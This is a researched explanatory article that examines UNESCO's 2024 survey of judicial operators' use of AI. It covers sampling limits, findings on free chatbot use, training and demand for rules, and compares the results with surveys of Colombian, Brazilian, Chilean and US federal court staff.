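# UNESCO's 2024 survey of how judges, prosecutors and lawyers use AI

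## How the survey was designed and who answered it

In late 2023 UNESCO asked people who work in and around courts whether they used artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. Of those who answered, 44% said they did, but only 9% said their organisation provided AI guidelines or training. UNESCO (2024) included both figures in the draft guidelines for courts that it released for public consultation in August 2024. Gutiérrez and Peralta's *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a working paper from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá, describes the survey more fully. Its first author, Juan David Gutiérrez, helped UNESCO design and run the survey.

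### Judicial operators and their tools

UNESCO already had contact with the professions it surveyed. Since 2013 it has trained judges, prosecutors and lawyers through its Judges' Initiative, mainly in the law on freedom of expression, access to information and the safety of journalists. *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, a profile on the European Training Platform, the EU's portal for legal training, gives the total as over 36,000 people in more than 160 countries. UNESCO (2022) later announced an online course on AI and the rule of law in seven languages. Tawfik Jelassi, the agency's assistant director-general for communication and information, said that close to 6,000 people took part in the course's first run, according to *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), Digital Watch's machine-made transcript of the session at which UNESCO presented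 the survey results.

UNESCO calls this audience "judicial operators". The draft guidelines define a judicial operator as a legal professional who takes part in the administration of justice or has an active legal role in a judicial process, such as a judge, a member of court support staff, a prosecutor or a lawyer. The survey used a slightly wider category, since Gutiérrez and Peralta also list arbitrators and legal researchers. Survey percentages for "judicial operators" therefore cover a mixed group that includes both judges who decide cases and private lawyers who are trying to win them.

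Courts were using AI well before chatbots. Since 2017, the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires has used Prometea to automate repetitive steps and draft legal opinions in cases governed by settled precedent. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has used Victor since 2019 to help check whether appeals meet an admissibility requirement called "general repercussion". Colombia's Constitutional Court uses PretorIA to sort *tutelas*, fast-track claims to protect fundamental rights, and to help select those it might review. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) at Oxford puts PretorIA's load at about 4,500 cases a day.

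The draft guidelines describe generative AI as systems that communicate in natural language, can answer fairly complex questions, and create text, images or sound in response to an instruction. In this survey that mostly meant chatbots such as ChatGPT. Victor does one job, known to the court that adopted it, but a chatbot can be asked for a summary, a translation or a whole draft judgment, and a clerk can open one in a browser without telling anybody. A court administration can list its case-sorting software, but it may not know how many of its judges consult a chatbot unless someone asks them.

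### Why UNESCO asked in 2023

UNESCO launched two earlier assessments of courts' needs on AI in 2022, according to the library notice for its training manual, *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* (2023). In one, 90% of 32 African countries asked for help building their judiciaries' capacity on AI. The other covered judicial actors in 100 countries and pointed to a need for better understanding of AI in the administration of justice. Both dealt with what courts needed to learn rather than how people in courts were using AI, which became a pressing question after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

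On 30 January 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on whether a health insurer could charge co-payments for the care of an autistic child. Gutiérrez's *ChatGPT in Colombian Courts*, published on Verfassungsblog the following month, describes the case as a relatively simple appeal in which Padilla took seven pages to uphold a lower court's decision in the child's favour. (Gutiérrez dates the ruling to 31 January; the Constitutional Court gives the 30th.) The ruling drew attention because Padilla had put questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into the text. In an Agence France-Presse report carried by Courthouse News, he said he suspected that many of his colleagues would start to construct their rulings with the help of AI, but hardly any data existed to check this prediction.

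The Constitutional Court reviewed the case after the survey had closed. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, dated 2 August 2024, the judges found no breach of due process, because Padilla had reached and reasoned his decision before he used ChatGPT. But they held that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, and they ordered the judiciary's governing council to publish guidance on generative AI within four months.

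In the other well-known incident of 2023, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm on 22 June to pay $5,000 over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the lawyers had stood by their research when challenged, and that Castel also made them write to every judge they had falsely identified as the author of one of six nonexistent opinions. Prateek Sibal, the UNESCO official who moderated the presentation of the survey results, called fictitious citations by American lawyers a real threat to the rule of law.

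Padilla announced in his ruling that he was consulting ChatGPT, and the New York lawyers were found out. Such cases become public only when someone discloses or detects them, so they are poor evidence of how common the practice is. Gutiérrez and Peralta state the motive for the survey in general terms, as judicial operators' growing interest in using chatbots for professional work. According to UNESCO's description of the launch session in ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), only a few countries had issued any rules for this use.

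### The questionnaire and its dates

UNESCO commissioned the Universidad de los Andes to design the questionnaire and analyse the answers. UNESCO sent the questionnaire to its own network of judicial operators.

Respondents first rated their familiarity with AI systems on a scale from "not at all" to "expert". They then reported whether and how often they used AI for work, how they got access to it (through their organisation, a free version or their own subscription) and what they used it for. People who used chatbots only for other purposes could say so, which keeps work use separate from private use. The remaining questions covered the risks respondents saw, any formal training they had received, whether their organisation had issued rules on AI, whether binding rules should exist and whether UNESCO should publish guidelines.

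UNESCO asked about AI tools in general and about generative AI in particular. An AI tool here is any software the respondent counts as AI, so two clerks using the same legal database could answer the general question differently if only one knew that its search function runs on machine learning. All the answers are self-reports, and a judge who pastes case files into a free chatbot has some reason not to mention it.

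Gutiérrez and Peralta used a similar questionnaire in a later survey, conducted in 2024, of Colombian court staff who were taking a course on AI. According to their conference paper, *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (2025), the questions mirrored UNESCO's but included additions, among them one on perceived barriers to adopting AI. UNESCO therefore seems not to have asked its respondents directly what held them back. A respondent who did not use AI might have distrusted it, lacked access to it or never thought of trying it.

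Sources give different dates for the survey. At the launch in May 2024, Gutiérrez said that it ran between September and December "this year", according to the transcript, but he must have meant 2023. UNESCO's timeline in the draft guidelines gives September 2023 to April 2024 for "undertaking" the survey. Most likely people answered in the last four months of 2023, and the remaining months were spent analysing the answers and writing the report. The answers therefore describe the use of AI about a year after ChatGPT appeared.

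UNESCO presented the results in Geneva on 29 May 2024, in a 45-minute session at the WSIS+20 Forum, a United Nations meeting on the information society. ITU's programme lists the session as a launch of the survey results. Digital Watch's heading mistakenly describes it as a launch of the guidelines, which were still in draft.

### Who answered

Gutiérrez and Peralta report that 563 judicial operators from 96 countries responded, an average of just under six per country. But 51% of them, or about 287 people, came from Latin America and the Caribbean. Even if all 33 sovereign states in that region were among the 96, the other 63 countries provided only about 276 answers, an average of little more than four each. That is too few to draw conclusions about judges in individual countries such as Kenya or Germany, and the worldwide averages largely reflect Latin American responses.

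The region may be heavily represented partly because of where the work was done. The university is in Bogotá. In November 2023, while the survey was open, Gutiérrez also helped teach a course on AI at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for judges from 18 countries in the region, according to a UNESCO notice on the GCED Clearinghouse, an online library on global citizenship education. No source connects the course with the survey, so this explanation is a guess.

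The split by profession would matter even more, but the published accounts don't give it. Gutiérrez named the professions when he presented the results, and he and Peralta list them in both of their 2025 papers, but without numbers. They do give numbers for their Colombian course, where 19% of respondents at the start were judges, 12.5% were magistrates and the rest were other staff. If 60% of UNESCO's respondents were practising lawyers and 55% of those lawyers used AI at work, the overall figure would be 44% even if only 27.5% of everyone else did. Nothing published rules this out, so it would be wrong to quote the result as "44% of judges".

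Then there is the question of how far 563 answers can stand for a whole profession. If UNESCO had drawn 563 people at random from all the world's judicial operators, and all of them had replied, the usual 95% margin of error for a result of 44% would be

1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 563) ≈ 0.041,

or about four percentage points either way. One could then say with some confidence that between 40% and 48% of the profession used AI tools at work. But the formula measures only the luck of the draw, and here there was no draw. UNESCO sent an invitation to people it already knew, and those who felt like answering did so. Statisticians call this a self-selected sample, and the four-point margin does not apply to it.

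The resulting error can be far larger than four points. If only 21% of the people UNESCO invited used AI at work, but these users were three times as likely to respond because the subject interested them, they would make up 44% of the answers. If users were instead half as likely to respond, out of caution, the same 44% would correspond to a true figure of about 61%. These response rates are invented, but neither is far-fetched. More answers would not have reduced this error. With 9,000 respondents, the formula would give a margin of one point, but the distortion would be just as large.

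Gutiérrez and Peralta do not say how many people received the invitation, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Brazil's National Council of Justice sent its own questionnaire to every active magistrate and court employee in 2024, so it could report that roughly one magistrate in eleven replied.

The survey more likely overstates AI use than understates it, though nobody can say by how much. UNESCO's network probably includes many people who have attended its courses, some of them on AI, and an invitation to a survey about AI appeals most to people already interested in it. If people with AI training were over-represented among the respondents, the share of the whole profession with formal training may have been even lower than the survey suggests.

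UNESCO is careful to report its headline finding as a share of "judicial operators surveyed", but others tend to drop the qualifier when they repeat it. In the press release *Asia-Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action*, UNDP, the UN's development agency, states that 44% of judicial operators "already use AI tools in their work", a claim about the whole profession that the sample cannot support.

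The sample supports claims about the people in it. Forty-four per cent of the 563 respondents, about 248 people, said they had used AI tools for work, so by the end of 2023 the practice clearly went well beyond one judge in Cartagena and a law firm in New York. The answers also show what kinds of task respondents gave to chatbots and what worried them, though the exact ranking might change with a different group. About 51 respondents (9%) reported that their organisation had guidelines on AI, so at least 197 of the 248 had used it for work without reporting any.

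## What respondents said about use, training and rules

Just over half of the 563 respondents had never used AI at work. Most of those who had used it relied on free versions, and at least four in five of them had no formal training. Most of the figures below come from Gutiérrez and Peralta, but those on access and on UNESCO guidelines come from Digital Watch's transcript of Gutiérrez's May 2024 presentation of the results.

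| Question | Answers | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 31% very familiar or expert; 41% moderately; 27% little or not at all | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Work use of any AI tool | 53% none; 24% sporadic; 20% frequent | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Work use of generative AI | 59% none; 25% sporadic; 13% frequent | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Means of access (users only) | 71% free version; 16% through employer; 12% own subscription | Digital Watch |
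| Sees risks in generative AI | 69% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Organisation has rules or guidelines on AI | 9% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Has had formal training | 9% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Wants binding rules on generative AI | 72% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Finds UNESCO guidelines pertinent | about 90% | Digital Watch |

### Familiarity with AI

UNESCO's draft guidelines state that 93% of the judicial operators surveyed "were familiar with AI technologies", but only 72% called themselves experts, very familiar or moderately familiar. The other 21 percentage points must come from the 27% whom Gutiérrez and Peralta describe as little or not at all familiar with AI. UNESCO apparently counted everyone who did not choose "not at all", including nearly 120 people who knew AI only slightly. That fits Gutiérrez's remark at the launch that very few people placed themselves at either end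 of the scale.

*Future-Proofing the Legal Profession*, an article from FAIR-PReSONS, a training initiative for justice professionals, gives the figure as 92%, citing a UNESCO press release from June 2024. The one-point difference probably comes from rounding.

Respondents rated their own familiarity with AI, and 31% described themselves as experts or very familiar. Only 9% of all respondents had any formal training in AI, so even if all of them were in this group, about seven in ten of its members had learned informally. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may well feel very familiar with it and still not know that it can invent a court ruling.

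### AI tools in general and chatbots

In the survey, 44% of respondents had used AI tools of any kind at work. This figure combines the 24% who used them sporadically, meaning monthly or just a few times, with the 20% who used them daily or weekly. Gutiérrez and Peralta's Spanish text presents these two percentages as shares of users, but they only make sense as shares of all respondents. In their English conference paper, they state more clearly that 44% had used AI at work and that half of those reported sporadic use.

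The three answers add up to 97%. Rounding can explain at most 1.5 of the missing 3 percentage points, so a few respondents must have skipped the question or given another answer.

Fewer respondents had used generative AI for work. Fifty-nine per cent had not, 25% had done so sporadically and 13% frequently. Users therefore made up about 38%, or some 214 people, compared with 248 for AI tools of any kind. If all 214 were also counted among the 248, the remaining 34 or so used only other kinds of AI. These probably included translation software and the search functions of legal databases, though the published accounts don't list them.

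Twenty percent of respondents used some AI tool at least weekly, while 13% used generative AI that often. Sporadic use was about the same for both, so frequent use accounts for nearly all of the difference in overall use. About a third of those who had used generative AI for work did so every week, and the rest used it occasionally.

At the launch, Gutiérrez said that just over 40% of respondents did not use chatbots for work and that around another 20% used them only for other purposes. Together, these groups roughly match the 59% who reported not using generative AI for work. About a third of the people who did not use chatbots for work therefore used them elsewhere, and about 58% of all respondents had used one. These figures are rounded and come from a spoken presentation. People who use chatbots only outside work matter to a court deciding whether it needs rules, because they could start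 using them on their cases at any time, without a new account or new skills.

UNESCO did not clearly distinguish AI from generative AI. According to its draft guidelines, 44% of respondents were already using "AI tools such as ChatGPT". In a September 2024 news release, UNESCO wrote that 44% were using AI, "particularly Generative AI chat-bots like ChatGPT". Lazzaro (2024) repeated this wording in a Fortune article, *Judges, courts, and lawyers are going wild for AI*.

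*Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026), from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, wrongly says that 44% of judicial professionals are "actively using ChatGPT in their work". Gutiérrez and Peralta give no separate figure for ChatGPT, and the share for all generative AI was 38%. "Actively" is also wrong, since more than half of the 44% used AI only occasionally. FAIR-PReSONS makes a similar mistake by saying that 44% use AI tools in their "everyday practice", when only 20% used them daily or weekly.

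The 44% covers all the professions surveyed, but people also commonly misread it as the share of judges. Apeejay News, for instance, reports that "44% of judges" already use AI tools like ChatGPT. The share for judges alone is unknown.

Some writers quote the result properly. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, her report to the General Assembly as UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, Satterthwaite (2025) refers to judicial operators who "had used AI for work-related activities". Diaz-Morales (2025) does the same in *AI and Gender in the Judicial System*, a post for the International Association of Women Judges. She adds that the survey has no analysis by gender, so it does not show whether women in the courts had the same access to these tools as men.

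### Free accounts and case files

Of the people who had used AI tools, 71% used a free version, 12% paid for their own subscription, and only 16% had a tool from their organisation. About five in six had therefore found the tool for themselves. (Gutiérrez described this group as people who had used AI tools "somehow", so it may include some who used them only in private.)

At the launch, Miriam Stankovich, a principal author of UNESCO's training toolkit for judges, urged the audience to distinguish between AI that people in the justice system use as individuals and AI that their organisation has adopted. Most of the use reported in this survey was individual.

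The distinction matters a great deal for confidential information. When a clerk pastes a witness statement into a chatbot to have it summarised, the text goes to the company that runs the chatbot. The terms of use for that account determine whether the company may store the text, train its models on it or let others see it. Gutiérrez and Peralta say that free versions threaten confidentiality because information may be shared with third parties.

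An organisation that buys a tool for its staff can negotiate these terms. It can insist that the provider not train on court documents, and it can decide which documents staff may enter. A clerk who uses a free account accepts the provider's standard terms. The court then has no contract with the provider and may never learn that part of a file has left its systems. A clerk who pays for a personal subscription may get a better chatbot, but the court still has no contract with the provider.

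The judge in Cartagena could ask ChatGPT his legal question without identifying the child, but pasting in the case file for a summary would have disclosed the child's medical history. Deleting the names would help, although in a small town the diagnosis, insurer and date might be enough to identify the child. A prosecutor who pasted in a file could likewise reveal an investigation, and a judge who asks a chatbot to polish a draft ruling discloses the outcome to an outside company before the parties have heard it.

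The 71% measures exposure, not actual leaks, because the published results do not include what people typed into their free accounts. UNESCO's draft guidelines still address the problem, and Lazzaro quotes a passage from them on prohibiting or restricting tools whose providers train on users' prompts.

### What people used chatbots for

According to Gutiérrez's presentation, respondents who used chatbots mostly searched for case law, legislation, legal doctrine or specific content. Writing was the next most common use, though respondents seldom had chatbots write whole documents from scratch. They used them to summarise texts, correct grammar, adjust tone and draft emails. They also used them for brainstorming, which Gutiérrez and Peralta call exploring ideas. None of these accounts includes percentages for the tasks, so only the rough order is known.

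The chatbots of 2023 were poorly suited to the most popular use. UNESCO explains in the draft guidelines that such a chatbot strings words together according to how likely they are to occur in combination. Unless it is connected to a legal database, it does not look up a ruling. It produces text that resembles one, with a plausible name, court and date, but the case may not exist. The two New York lawyers were misled in this way, and the draft mentions similar incidents in South Africa and Brazil. At the launch, Gutiérrez warned about using chatbots as search engines and distinguished general-purpose products from chatbots built for legal work.

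When a chatbot is used to search for precedents, a false answer may end up in a judgment, though the search can usually be done without giving any names. Editing can expose confidential passages because the chatbot needs the whole text, but the author knows what the text should say and can spot mistakes fairly easily. Summarising carries both risks, because the user hands over the document and may rely on the summary instead of reading it.

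The published accounts of the UNESCO results give no figure for how many users checked the answers they got. UNESCO may well have asked, since the similar Colombian questionnaire had a question on how people used chatbot output. The accounts show only that respondents were aware that chatbots make mistakes, because they named the quality of the output among the risks. They may still not have checked the answers, since looking up each case in an official database takes time and people turn to a chatbot largely to save time.

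Digital Watch's automatic summary of the session says that respondents used AI for searching and drafting "but not for decision-making". Gutiérrez's presentation, as transcribed on the same page, contains no such finding, and it would be hard to establish with a questionnaire. A judge who asks a chatbot which precedents apply and follows them would probably report using AI for searching. But the chatbot would still have influenced the decision if it left out a precedent that supported the opposite ruling.

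### Risks, guidance and training

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents, or about 388 people, saw risks in using generative AI in the administration of justice. Gutiérrez and Peralta list as risks the quality of the generated text, breaches of data protection, copyright infringement and the opacity of the systems. In his presentation, Gutiérrez also mentioned information security, integrity and bias. No published table shows whether users worried more or less than non-users. At least 7% of respondents both used generative AI at work and saw risks in it, because the shares for the two groups, 38% and 69%, add up to 107%. The overlap could be as high as 38%.

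Nine per cent of respondents reported that their organisation had guidelines or regulations on AI, and 9% reported that they had received formal training in how to use it.

UNESCO merged two separate results, 9% for guidelines and 9% for training. Its draft guidelines say that 9% of respondents reported that their organisations "had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training". Lazzaro and FAIR-PReSONS repeat this, and UNDP (2026) reports that only 9% received "any institutional training or guidance". The merged figure is correct only if the same people reported both guidelines and training. If nobody reported both, the figure would be 18%. The correct figure is therefore between 9% and 18%, or about 51 to 101 people, and nobody can narrow it down without the individual answers.

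In the merged version, UNESCO also attributes the training to respondents' employers. Gutiérrez and Peralta write only that respondents had received formal training, which could have come from a university, a bar association or UNESCO's own online course. Satterthwaite avoids both problems by citing the 9% only for guidelines.

A respondent who reported no guidelines may not have known of any. Still, the low figure is believable because UNESCO's draft names only five countries with published official principles or guidance on AI in the justice system (Australia, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), and some of that guidance dates from 2024, after people had answered the survey.

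How many of the people using AI at work had been trained to do so? The published accounts don't cross the two answers, but the totals set a limit. Suppose that every respondent with formal training also used AI at work. Trained users would then make up 9 of the 44 points, and the share of users without training would be

(44 − 9) / 44 = 35 / 44 ≈ 0.80,

or four in five. That is the lowest the share can be, apart from rounding, because any trained respondent who did not use AI would push it up. If people with training were no more likely to use AI than anybody else, only about 4 of the 44 points would be trained users, and 91% of users would have had no training.

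At least 59% of the respondents who used AI at work had neither formal training nor any guidelines that they knew of. Users made up 44% of respondents, while 9% had training and 9% knew of guidelines. Even if those two groups did not overlap and consisted entirely of users, they would account for only 18 of the 44 percentage points, leaving 26 with neither.

Some respondents without formal training had probably read widely or learned from colleagues, but their employers had little assurance of what they knew. "Formal training" could also mean anything from an afternoon seminar to a semester's course.

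### Views on rules

Respondents wanted more regulation than they had. Seventy-two per cent thought there should be binding rules on the use of generative AI by judicial staff and lawyers. UNDP gives 73%, a negligible difference, but doesn't mention that the question was about generative AI. Support for "mandatory regulation" of AI in general might have been different, because it would also cover the case-sorting systems courts had used for years.

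Nearly three-quarters of these professionals wanted rules, but the published result covers rules for judicial staff and for lawyers together, so it does not show how many wanted limits on their own conduct. Some surely did. But a judge may have been thinking of lawyers who submit invented citations, and a lawyer may have been thinking of judges who let a chatbot write their reasons. The result also does not show what the rules should contain, since people who want chatbots banned from court and people who want official permission to use them could both have answered yes.

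About 90% of respondents said it would be pertinent for UNESCO to launch guidelines, the most lopsided result in the survey and the one closest to UNESCO's plans. Apeejay News reported this as over 90% wanting "better guidelines and instruction", but the question was about guidelines from UNESCO and did not mention instruction. The figure is less impressive than it looks because UNESCO was asking its own network about non-binding guidelines, and respondents had little reason to say no.

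The share of respondents who called for binding rules, 72%, is better evidence of a demand for rules than the share who welcomed guidelines from UNESCO, because binding rules burden those who must obey them. At least 18% of respondents, about 100 people, must have welcomed the guidelines without calling for binding rules.

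## How the results compare with other surveys of courts

UNESCO's 563 respondents were volunteers from a network of unknown size. The 44% can be checked against surveys that put similar questions to better-defined groups. Gutiérrez and Peralta describe three surveys of Colombian court staff from 2024, two of which they ran. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024) analyses a survey by the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's judiciary. Lillo's lecture slides for judges, *Inteligencia Artificial en la Justicia*, give figures for civil judges in Chile. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed federal judges in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*.

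| Survey | Invited | Answered | Question | Yes | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, late 2023 | UNESCO's network, size unpublished | 563 | Used AI tools for work | 44% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Colombia, start of course, February–March 2024 | 1,400 court staff enrolled in an AI course | 1,391 | Used AI tools for work | 34% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Colombia, end of course, April–June 2024 | The same 1,400 | 824 | Used AI tools for work | 56% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
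| Colombia, judiciary's governing council, July 2024 | All court staff, about 38,000 | 3,152 | Used an AI tool that makes work easier or faster | 29% | Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Brazil, May–June 2024 | All active magistrates and court staff | 1,681 magistrates, 16,844 staff | Used or tried generative AI, at work or elsewhere | about 50% | Maranhão; counts from Gutiérrez and Peralta |
| Chile, date not given | Civil judges, number not given | Not given | Use AI in judicial work | 10% | Lillo |
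| United States, December 2025 | Random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges | 112 | Used any of 12 named AI tools in judicial work | 62% | Jaitley and colleagues |

Gutiérrez and Peralta give 16,844 as both the number of magistrates in Brazil and the number of staff who answered. The figure fits the staff, because it is 6% of the 278,755 people in that group, which matches the reported response rate. But they also report that the 1,681 magistrates who answered were 9.1% of all magistrates, which would put the total at about 18,500. The magistrate count therefore needs correcting, and is probably the staff figure repeated by mistake.

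### Colombian court staff

The closest comparison is from Colombia, where participants in a 50-hour AI course answered questionnaires that Gutiérrez and Peralta modelled on UNESCO's. When the course began, 34% of participants had used AI tools for work and 26% had used generative AI, compared with 44% and 38% in UNESCO's survey. Gutiérrez and Peralta's conference paper wrongly describes UNESCO's 44% as the lower figure. The participants had volunteered for the course, so they had probably used AI more than their colleagues.

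The governing council's survey supports the same conclusion. The council wrote to all court staff, and 29% of those who answered said they had used an AI tool that made their work easier or faster. The question's wording may have lowered this figure a little, since someone who had tried a chatbot and found it useless could truthfully answer no.

Only about 8% of Colombia's court staff answered the council's survey. The reported margin of error, 1.67 percentage points, is what the formula for a random sample gives for 3,152 answers from a workforce of that size. But the staff chose whether to answer, so the margin is as little use here as it would be for UNESCO's survey. If people who used AI were more likely to reply, the true share of users was below 29%.

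The two Colombian groups differed much more in how they got access. At the start of the course, 79% of those who answered this question used free versions, which is close to UNESCO's 71%. In the council's survey only 42% did, while 31% had a licence from the judiciary. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that part of the difference may be due to a pilot scheme in which the council gave some staff licences for Microsoft's Copilot. If they are right, many people use free accounts because their court offers nothing else.

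The Colombian answers also help show whether people in courts want binding rules for themselves or only for others, which UNESCO's published result leaves open. In separate questions at the start of the course, 75% of respondents wanted binding rules on chatbots for judges, court staff and prosecutors, and 76% wanted them for lawyers. All the respondents worked for the judiciary, so most of them were asking for limits on their own conduct.

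### Before and after the course

Over the course, the share of respondents who had used any AI tool for work rose from 34% to 56%, and the share who had used generative AI rose from 26% to 44%. Among those who said how they handled a chatbot's answers, the share who used those answers without checking or correcting them fell from 4% to 1%.

Gutiérrez and Peralta write in their conference paper that the training "significantly improved" familiarity with AI, but in their longer working paper they say that the data support only hypotheses about the course's effects. One reason is that 1,391 people answered at the start and only 824 at the end. About 480 people reported using AI tools for work at the start and about 460 at the end, so the share went up because there were 567 fewer answers.

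Suppose that nobody changed their habits and that everyone who disappeared between the two surveys was a non-user. The share of users at the end would then have been

478 / 824 ≈ 0.58,

slightly more than the 56% reported. Nobody should believe this extreme case, but a milder version is plausible. If 75% of the users and 51% of the non-users had answered the second survey, the share would have risen from 34% to 44% without a single new user. The respondents at the start and end were similar in age, gender and position, but that does not show that they were equally interested in AI.

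Matching each person's answers would have solved this problem, but Gutiérrez and Peralta had no code linking the first questionnaire to the second. They therefore could not count how many people changed from "no" to "yes" and how many changed from "yes" to "no". McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, requires those counts. Even with matched answers, the researchers could not have known what would have happened without the course, since people might have started using chatbots that spring anyway. They would also have needed a comparison group of similar staff who did not take the course.

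The rise in familiarity is better evidence of change. At the start, 37% of respondents (about 516 people) called themselves at least moderately familiar with AI, and at the end 85% (about 703 people) did. Drop-out could have raised the percentage but not the number of people, so at least 180 or so participants must have come to rate themselves higher. Nobody tested whether they also understood AI better.

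The fall in unchecked use involves very few people, about 19 of 522 respondents at the start of the course and 6 of 468 at the end. By then the participants had also spent weeks learning to use AI responsibly, so they knew which answer their teachers hoped for. The riskiest common use, searching for case law with chatbots, did not become less common. About 59% of those who reported how they used chatbots at work searched this way, both before and after the course, although it had stressed that chatbots are unreliable.

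Gutiérrez and Peralta also report that daily use of AI tools at work rose from 5% to 17%, and that daily or weekly use reached 24%. These figures cannot be right if 56% had used AI for work. Their chart for the end of the course shows 17.1% for daily use, 6.9% for weekly, 11.2% for monthly and 3.8% for occasional use. These add up to only 39%, less than the 44% for generative AI alone. The values seem to have been shifted by one category. If 17.1% is the share who had never used AI, daily use was 6.9%, weekly use was 11.2%, and total work use comes to the reported 56%. Daily or weekly use would then have risen from 10.5% to about 18%.

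### What counts as use

Maranhão writes that about half of the Brazilian respondents had some experience of generative AI, though not necessarily in their court work. Including use outside work makes the result look higher than UNESCO's. The matching figure in UNESCO's survey is the roughly 58% who had used a chatbot for any purpose, and at the start of the Colombian course it was 48%, so Brazil falls between the other two.

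Most Brazilian users (79%, according to Gutiérrez and Peralta) also used generative AI only sporadically, so only about a tenth of all respondents used it regularly. In UNESCO's survey, 13% used it for work at least weekly.

The first Colombian course survey shows how much the definition of use matters, because the same people answered each version of the question at the same time. Twenty-six per cent had used generative AI for work, and 34% had used some AI tool for work. Including use outside work raises the figures to 48% for generative AI and 60% for any AI tool. Any of these four figures could be described as the share of court staff who "use AI".

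The Brazilian survey also gives a reason to suspect that people under-report their use. According to Maranhão, most respondents said they did not tell colleagues or superiors when they used generative AI, and some were unsure whether using it was lawful or ethical. Someone who hides their use from a supervisor may also hesitate to admit it in a questionnaire from the body that oversees the courts.

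### What counts as AI

In Chile, 10% of the civil judges surveyed said they used AI in their judicial work. Lillo also reports that 24% used speech recognition software without identifying it as AI. Speech recognition is AI by almost any technical definition, since it relies on models trained on recorded speech. If it is counted, between 24% and about 34% of the judges used AI, depending on how much the two groups overlapped, which is at least twice the share who said they did.

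The slides do not give the number of judges surveyed or the date of the survey, only that the research project runs from 2023 to 2026. They mention UNESCO's guidelines of December 2025, so the lecture is no older than that, but the survey could be. The 10% therefore can't show that Chilean judges lag behind anyone. It is more useful as a warning about questions that, like UNESCO's, let respondents decide what counts as AI. Some of the 53% who told UNESCO that they had never used AI at work may have used dictation software for their rulings without counting it as AI.

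Jaitley and colleagues avoided this problem by asking judges how often they used each of 12 named tools. Six were general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and six were built for legal work, such as the AI research functions of the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. A judge who thinks of Westlaw as a database and not as AI would still report using it. The legal tools were more popular than the chatbots, so a question about chatbots alone would have produced a lower figure than 62%. But the list left out speech recognition, so a judge who used only that would have counted as a non-user.

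### Federal judges at the end of 2025

The American survey is the only one in the table with a random sample. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* quotes Daniel Linna, one of the lead researchers, as saying it is the first random-sample study of federal judges' AI use that the team knows of. Jaitley and colleagues divided the 1,738 active judges of four types into groups and randomly selected about 29% of each group. They emailed the questionnaire on 2 December 2025 and closed the survey on 19 December, after three reminders.

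Of the judges who answered, 22% used at least one AI tool weekly or daily, 20% monthly, 20% rarely and 38% never. The margin of sampling error for the 62% who had used a tool is about nine percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not reply are a larger source of uncertainty. If they were half as likely to have used a tool as those who replied, the share for the whole sample would be about 38%. Response rates ranged from 34% among bankruptcy judges to 12% among appeals judges, only six of whom answered.

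Legal research was the most common use, as it was in UNESCO's survey. Thirty per cent of judges reported using AI for it themselves, and 40% said other people in their chambers did. The second figure is too low if American clerks keep quiet about their use of AI, as the Brazilian respondents did.

Training was more common than in UNESCO's survey, but most judges had still received none from their courts. Forty-six per cent said that court administration had not offered any training on AI, and 16% were not sure. About 39% had been offered training, and three-quarters of them attended, or roughly 29% of all respondents. UNESCO's figure for formal training two years earlier was 9%, though its respondents were a much more varied group.

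Rules had also become more common, but they differed from one judge to the next. About a third of the judges allowed the people in their chambers to use AI, and some of these encouraged it. Twenty per cent formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without formally banning it, and 24% had no official policy.

### Why the figures differ

The wording of the questions explains much of the difference between UNESCO's result and those from Brazil and Chile. It cannot easily explain why the figure at the start of the Colombian course was ten points lower, since the questions were so similar.

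The dates don't explain that gap either. UNESCO's respondents answered first, when chatbots were newest, so if timing were decisive, their figure should have been the lowest. Use has probably grown since then. Gutiérrez and Peralta cite a 2023 survey by the legal information company LexisNexis in which 36% of American lawyers had used generative AI, and one by its sister company Law360 Pulse from the winter of 2024–25 in which more than half used it for legal tasks. The American judges' 62% fits this trend, but their rate of weekly or daily use, 22%, is barely above the 20% that UNESCO found in 2023. The surveys covered different groups, so they can't show how fast use in courts has grown.

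Profession is a more promising explanation, because UNESCO's survey included private lawyers and the Colombian ones did not. But lawyers could have raised the average to 44% only if they used AI more than the other respondents. The 36% in the LexisNexis survey doesn't suggest that they did, though that survey covers only one country. Position within a court also seems to matter. In Brazil, 23% of magistrates who used generative AI had a paid version, compared with 8% of other staff who used it.

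Recruitment probably explains a good part of the gap. Seventy-two per cent of UNESCO's respondents called themselves at least moderately familiar with AI, almost twice the share at the start of the Colombian course. UNESCO's invitation evidently reached or attracted people who already knew the subject. Differences between Colombia and the other 95 countries may also explain some of the gap. UNESCO could narrow down the cause by publishing its Latin American answers separately and by profession, since about half of its respondents came from the region.

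## How UNESCO used the results to argue for court guidelines

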